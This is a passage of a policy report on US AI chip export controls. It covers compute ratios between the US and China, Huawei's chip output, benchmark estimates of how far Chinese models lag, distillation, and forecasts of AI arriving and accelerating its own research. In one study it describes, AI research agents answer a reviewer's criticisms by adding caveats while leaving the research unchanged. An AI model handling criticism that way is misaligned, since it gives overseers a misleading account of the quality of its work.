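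Comparisons with the United States vary even more, mainly because they measure different things. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. It counted an H20 and a Blackwell as one chip each, though the Blackwell is many times faster, so the ratio greatly understates the American advantage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared total performance instead and found that the United States had about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. That study covers only the supercomputers its researchers could identify, and some Chinese ones are probably secret.

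Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 is for national compute in October 2026. His ratio between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart is smaller, at 3.5 to 1, because several American companies split the national total. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1. This ratio can be higher than the national one because many of China's chips, such as the H20, are better suited to running models than to training them.

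Anthropic's figure of 11 to 1 is a forecast that assumes the United States tightens its restrictions. Anthropic credits it only to "one study", but the figure is compatible with Parrack's. If China has one unit of compute for every nine in the United States and loses the fifth of its compute that it rents, the ratio becomes 9 / 0.8, or about 11 to 1. The forecasters may have reached their figure differently, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Parrack has underestimated the present advantage.

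| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Source | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | CSIS | Number of chips, projected for the end of 2025 |
| 3.5 | Parrack | Leading company in each country, 2026 |
| 5 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 |
| 9 | Parrack | National compute, 2026 |
| 11 | Anthropic | Future access to compute if the controls tighten |
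| 16 | ServerNews | Compute for training, 2026 |

Licensing decisions could change these ratios quickly. Before the H200 decision, the Institute for Progress estimated that selling China the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Trump declined to approve, would cut the American advantage to less than 4 to 1. If all American chip companies sold comparable products to China without much restraint, China could have 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States.

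### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Anthropic also wrote that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These numbers come from a deliberately generous case in McGuire's study of the two companies' plans, in which Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his central case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the figures fall to about 2 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. The percentage drops between the two years even though Huawei doubles its output, because Nvidia makes more chips each year and improves them faster.

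Epoch AI's newer estimate, made in September (2026), also puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at slightly less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The gap in actual performance is probably wider, since Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as an H100, although the two chips' specifications are much closer.

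Production ratios of about 25 to 1 are consistent with a national ratio of 9 to 1 because Nvidia sells its chips around the world, including some to China, and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker. China has also accumulated foreign chips and rents others, which helps make up for weak production at home. The Institute for Progress expects chips designed in the United States to provide about 65 per cent of China's compute in 2027, according to ServerNews.

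Huawei's output depends on foreign supplies too. Of its 1.5 million chips for 2026, half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest need stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

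The reasons for Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power would change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, which together give it a lead of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's chips should do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, so its total lead would still be about 100 to 1. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running models, the 2028 gap would be only 32 to 1.

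### Fit with limiting present capability

The chip rules greatly reduced what China could buy. Zakaria cites an estimate that the leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. McGuire says China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China had kept buying that share of the world's AI compute, it would have bought 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents. Its legal purchases came to 460,000. Diverted and rented chips made up a good part of the difference, and more of it each year.

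The rules were therefore poorly designed in several respects for limiting what Chinese developers could train and run at the time. The 2022 limit on link speed left chips on sale that were nearly as good for training as the banned ones. The 2023 limit on total processing performance (TPP) fixed that problem but left out memory, just before running models became much more important. Until November 2026, the controls depended on who owned a chip, although developers care mainly about whether they can use it.

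National totals may also be the wrong test. CSIS argues that China only needs enough chips in one place for a single developer to keep up. It thought China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. The routes that stayed open were large enough to supply these chips. As further evidence, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of banned Blackwell chips in six leading Chinese models from four companies.

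Even so, Chinese companies remained short of chips to serve their customers. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. These chips would provide nearly as much compute as China rents in total. The Bureau returned the applications without acting on them.

### Fit with degrading future capability

The same gaps did much less harm to the aim of keeping China from making advanced chips. A Chinese company that rents a Blackwell in Johor gets the chip's computing power but learns nothing about how to make one. It may also buy fewer chips from Huawei. The gaps that mattered for this aim were the sales of chipmaking equipment, the dies that TSMC made for Huawei and the memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the ban.

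Despite those gaps, the controls on equipment and memory suited their purpose better than the chip rules did. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and SMIC still cannot print transistors as densely as TSMC. Huawei can connect thousands of weaker chips into one system, but memory limits how many chips it can make.

Closing the routes to American chips could speed up Chinese progress on chips somewhat. Huawei's software is hard to use, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. Developers with no alternative would have to keep trying, and Huawei would learn from their problems what to fix. DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Singh. The November rule therefore helps limit present capability but makes it somewhat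 harder to keep Chinese hardware behind.

The production estimates are also less reassuring for Washington after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But it would be at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026, and more than all the compute China had in 2026.

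## How far Chinese models trail and how much the controls explain

In 2026, the United States had about nine times as much compute as China, but the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only about half a year. Supporters of the controls credit them with that lead, while critics treat its small size as proof that the controls failed. Settling the argument would require knowing how far behind China would be without the controls.

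### Measurements in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. American companies built every model that has led the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

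CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Its method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as students. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

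*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the scale it reports, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solved it half the time.

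CAISI included two tests with unpublished questions. Developers can practise for public tests or accidentally train on answers posted online. In three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish suggested a lag of only two months. The Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the export controls, but CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

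The British government's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap. It estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

That month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes tested together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and gives no lag in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

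*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), used early results to place Kimi K3 at 155.5 on Epoch AI's scale of general capability. American models had reached that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. This backward-looking gap can be shorter than the forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its launch.

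Newer estimates remain in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (November 2026) gives that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). ChinaTalk puts the general gap at six to seven months and would add about two more, because American companies often withhold their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

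### Why leaderboards show smaller gaps

Public leaderboards suggest China has almost caught up. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported a gap of 2.7 per cent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3 per cent on another leaderboard, LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) adds that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

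A small percentage gap and a lag of several months can both accurately describe how far a Chinese model trails. The percentage compares two scores on the same day, while the lag depends on how long American developers took to get from the lower score to the higher one. On Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K3 was less than 3 per cent below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 160, yet American models had passed Kimi K3's level about five months earlier.

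The percentage gap between two models' Arena ratings means very little. Users vote for the better of two answers, and the site converts the votes into ratings. If the leader is rated 1,500, a model rated 2.7 per cent lower is about 40 points behind, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent, even though the votes would be the same.

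Scores also bunch together once a test becomes easy. On MMLU, a popular knowledge test, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 in 2024, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so models of all dates should not be compared on one fixed set of benchmarks.

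How far Chinese models appear to trail depends a lot on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its widely used Intelligence Index in October 2026, it based 60 per cent of the new version on tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open one, which was Chinese, widened from 3 points to 12. An updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 against the leader's 58, only weeks after the model had seemed almost level on LiveBench. The new index also has harder and longer tasks, so the private tests do not explain all of the widening. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, still led one of the coding tests, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

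By late November the gap on this index was 18 points, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the lag could grow to nine months.

| Date | Source | Chinese model | Basis of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Epoch AI | Best at each date | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
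| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, partly private tests | 8 months |
| July 2026 | NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | British government study | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's scale, early results | 4.4–5.3 months |
| October 2026 | The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | LiveBench | 3 per cent |
| November 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
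| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points |

Leaderboards are still useful for judging how well models compete for customers, many of whom need only ordinary coding or writing. A government worried about what the most capable models could do in a cyberattack should pay more attention to hard private tests.

### A China without controls

Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first chip rules, so it cannot show whether the gap changed when the rules began. American companies also had advantages other than chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian points out that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. China might therefore have trailed even with unlimited access to chips.

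The French company Mistral provides a rough comparison. It could buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored in January. Permission to buy chips is not enough to put a developer at the frontier.

The Institute for Progress has estimated how far behind China's shortage of compute should leave it. In ChinaTalk's account, the Institute found that leading American companies had about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and inferred from past progress that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute may have used a different method, but a simple calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that the compute for frontier training runs grows 4.2-fold a year, as McGuire estimates, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together they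 move the frontier forward by a factor of 12.6 a year, so:

Lag = ln 16 / ln 12.6 ≈ 1.09 years ≈ 13 months

Better methods alone would take two and a half years to make up a sixteenfold difference in compute. The actual lag is shorter because Chinese developers also add compute every year.

The Institute estimated that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months, relying partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers. ChinaTalk thinks other ways of following closely behind American companies help a little more, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of them. That total is suspect because it leaves almost nothing for Chinese developers' own efficiency to explain.

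The 13 months are also an estimate of the lag caused by the whole difference in compute, and the controls caused only part of that difference. American companies would have bought more chips anyway because they have more money. If their compute advantage without controls had been between 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, the same formula gives a lag of roughly five to eight and a half months. The controls would then account for about five to eight of the 13 months. If Chinese companies make up half of that by following closely, the controls would explain two to four months of the observed gap. This is a rough guess, since nobody knows what the ratio would have been.

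The British figures showed China's lag shrinking until mid-2026, which is a problem for the view that controls set China back further over time. If the difference in hardware compounds, the lag should lengthen each year. Either copying and loopholes have offset the growing difference in chips, or progress in models depends less on compute than the formula assumes.

### How much distillation contributes

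Copying a good solution takes much less compute than finding one. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer that distils the resulting answers does not have to spend compute on the failed attempts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that Chinese developers also use American models to write training problems, clean up data and grade their own models' answers.

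In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The worked examples DeepSeek used to train R1 contained about 6.4 billion. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek's detected share was therefore tiny, yet its V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested.

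Measuring the effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the data. The nearest thing to an experiment is ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 not to distil other companies' models. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. In a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap with the frontier, and that surpassing it would be difficult. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes another report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

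Saif Khan, who recommended equipment controls in 2020, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which here means training on answers copied from American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an author at the AI company Zyphra, disputes that distillation is so important. The author argues that developers mostly use copied answers to get a model started, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Chinese companies copy because it is cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and China has plenty of experts. On this view, losing access to American answers would make training more expensive but might not set China back by half a year.

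The White House alleged that Moonshot improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic had launched Fable only 37 days before Kimi K3 came out and switched it off for about half that time, so any contribution from Fable probably came late in training.

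### Published ideas, efficiency and American chips

Chinese developers would learn from American ones even without distillation, because one company's success shows its rivals what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. ChinaTalk adds that specialised training data often becomes much cheaper a few months after the leading companies buy it.

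Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. One of DeepSeek's inventions, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But American companies can apply the methods DeepSeek publishes to far more chips. Companies with more compute can also run more experiments, which is why ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much of China's success.

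A simpler explanation is that Chinese developers kept using American hardware. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand. If so, the model is poor evidence of what China can do under controls that work. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that closing the loopholes would create a lead of years. But on the simple formula, even a hundredfold advantage in compute would give a lead of only about 22 months, and that assumes no copying.

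Benchmark scores also don't measure how chip shortages affect customers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that days after launching Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot publicly admitted the model was running very slowly.

### Two readings of DeepSeek's R1

When DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for about $6 million seemed to make the chip controls pointless. Stanford later judged that R1 had matched the best American model in February 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

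Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to do more with less. Supporters blamed the delay in imposing them. Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before the controls, and could legally buy H800s for a year afterwards. Jimmy Goodrich of the research organisation RAND told them that an earlier ban on the H800 would have made DeepSeek's model harder to produce.

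Both readings fitted what people knew at the time. R1 was a weak test of the H800 ban because it came out 15 months after the government moved to ban the chip, near the start of the period in which Grunewald's estimates suggest a chip ban should begin to affect new models.

DeepSeek's results over the rest of 2025 fit the supporters' account better. On Epoch AI's index, R1 was about 2 points behind OpenAI's o3-mini, which was released the same month. By December, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6, roughly Google's level in March, while Google's newest model scored 154. The gap had grown to more than 9 points, as one would expect if DeepSeek was running short of good chips. But these scores have margins of error of several points, and DeepSeek may have had other difficulties. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again in 2026, apparently with rented American chips.

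### Slower releases after November 2026

Chinese developers now face stronger safeguards against distillation and the new restrictions on renting chips abroad. Anthropic says its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports the first delays, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule, partly because of the safeguards. The rule on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around mid-2027.

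Since the two restrictions overlap, a slowdown alone would not show that the chip rule works, but its timing should help separate their effects. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the safeguards to affect smaller updates first and the compute limits to affect the large training runs behind new flagships. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. In July 2026, before the rule, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around December 23, with a 90 per cent range ending on February 22. If Moonshot misses that date, the safeguards are a more likely cause than the rule.

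The strongest evidence that the controls work would be a slowdown later in 2027 among the developers that rented the most chips abroad. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei to use its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more than these two, lost compute is the likely reason. ByteDance's progress would be especially informative because it rents chips abroad but had already given up distillation.

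If Chinese developers lose their rented compute and their models are still only six to eight months behind on private tests at the end of 2027, that would count against the controls. The evidence would be especially strong if they had trained their flagship models on Huawei's chips. But if they had found other chips to rent, the same result would show only that the rule had not cut off their access to compute. Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe.

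The lag also changes when American companies speed up or slow down, so the pace of Chinese progress is a better measure of the controls' effect. Before the rule, scaling01 found that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year on Epoch AI's scale and Zhipu 16.2. A clear fall below those rates would be better evidence that the controls are working than a wider gap caused by a new American model.

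## The evidence on how soon transformative AI will arrive

Export controls may explain roughly two to four months of China's lag so far. A delay of that length would be decisive under some forecasts of AI and trivial under others. People usually argue about this as a matter of timelines, a word that covers four questions: when a capability arrives, how much a few months of lead are worth at that point, how easily a rival can copy the capability, and how much it depends on compute.

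Export controls can delay a capability only if they take effect before it arrives. A ban on chip sales that takes 12 to 30 months to affect new models would be too late for a capability that arrives in ten. Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends on how valuable a lead is. If a rival can copy a capability cheaply, withholding chips will not delay the rival for long. Because the controls mainly restrict compute, they work only to the extent that compute limits what developers can do. Two people may both expect human-level AI in 2028 and still disagree about the controls, because one thinks China would copy it within months and the other thinks China would lack the chips to run it.

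### Forecasts and their definitions

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and his proposed test is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg in November. The two forecasts are compatible even though Legg's date is earlier, because "Minimal AGI" means an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, and very few people could have derived general relativity.

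In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. That would put its arrival in 2027 or 2028, about a year later than he forecast in January 2025.

All of these forecasters have a stake in their predictions. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to AGI, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Amodei's dates also strengthen the case for controls that would hold back his Chinese competitors. But company leaders see unreleased models months before anyone else, so their forecasts are still some evidence of when AGI will arrive.

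Researchers as a group have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 of them, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, also reported a 10 per cent chance by 2027. A constant chance of about 2.9 per cent a year fits both figures and gives a full distribution:

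Probability of arrival by year *y* = 1 − e<sup>−0.029(*y* − 2023)</sup>

The survey by Grace and colleagues implies an 18 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2030, rising to 29 per cent by 2035 and 66 per cent by 2060. The survey is now a poor guide to the next few years because it predates reasoning models and useful agents. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When respondents were asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the chance did not reach 50 per cent until 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

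Narrower forecasts are easier to check. In October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind would report by late 2027 that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model had not crossed any of them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

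Even an accurate forecast of AGI would leave the date of transformative AI uncertain, because companies and armed forces need time to put a new model to use. However, a model that finds software vulnerabilities could affect the balance of power within weeks.

### The trend in task length

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measurement of progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of this form:

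*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Jack Clark, 2026) gives the horizons for leading models since 2022. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the figures are METR's.

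| Year | Model | Time horizon | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 10 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours | 9 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 2 |

AI time horizons doubled about every four to five months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying the horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tenfold rise in 2024 was therefore less impressive than it looked, and the ninefold rise in 2025 was more impressive.

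The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at one doubling every four months, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

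The newest models are too capable for the test to measure reliably. R&D World reports an estimate of 71 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five working years, and METR did not consider the estimate robust. In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

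### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

The best case for longer timelines comes from records of how agents perform inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks with a clear right answer, whereas real work often involves vague instructions and faulty tools. METR's human times also come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may need only a tenth as long.

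Starting from 16 minutes would not by itself delay AI by much. Agents would need about five doublings to reach a full working day of eight hours, which would take until mid-2028 at METR's pace. But Naam also finds that the 80 per cent length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. If it doubled only once a year, agents would reach a working day in late 2031.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks give more support to short timelines. *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length at which they succeeded 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven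 months. This is compatible with METR's trend.

The two sets of figures differ because agents have become able to finish some long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. A researcher who checks the results can already benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, but a company that wanted to replace the researcher would need an agent whose reliability was closer to Naam's standard. Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

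### Tests of AI as an AI researcher

AI that could do AI research would make later capabilities arrive sooner and a lead more valuable. Agents do best at such research when they can check their progress against a score. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a method for a weak model to teach a stronger one. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic applied the copies' best method to one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

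Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks with no built-in score. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but both of their papers received clear rejections, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

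The agents' main weakness was judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Their own review tool never accepted a draft, and they responded to its criticisms by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

Before the experiments, twelve collaborators predicted the results. Their median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

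Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. It is also unclear how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions. If most progress comes from improving a known score, agents could speed it up greatly even if they can't write a good paper.

### Acceleration inside the companies

Anthropic's internal data suggest that AI may already be speeding up its own development. Models' scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the data and interviewing staff, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current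 acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain.

The result surprised even people who expected rapid progress. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a separate review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk (METR, 2026).

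There are several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which agents do best, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because companies also spend on staff, experiments and data. If spending is the main cause, progress should slow once investors stop increasing it.

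Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it had invited the review while preparing to go public, although METR reached its own conclusions.

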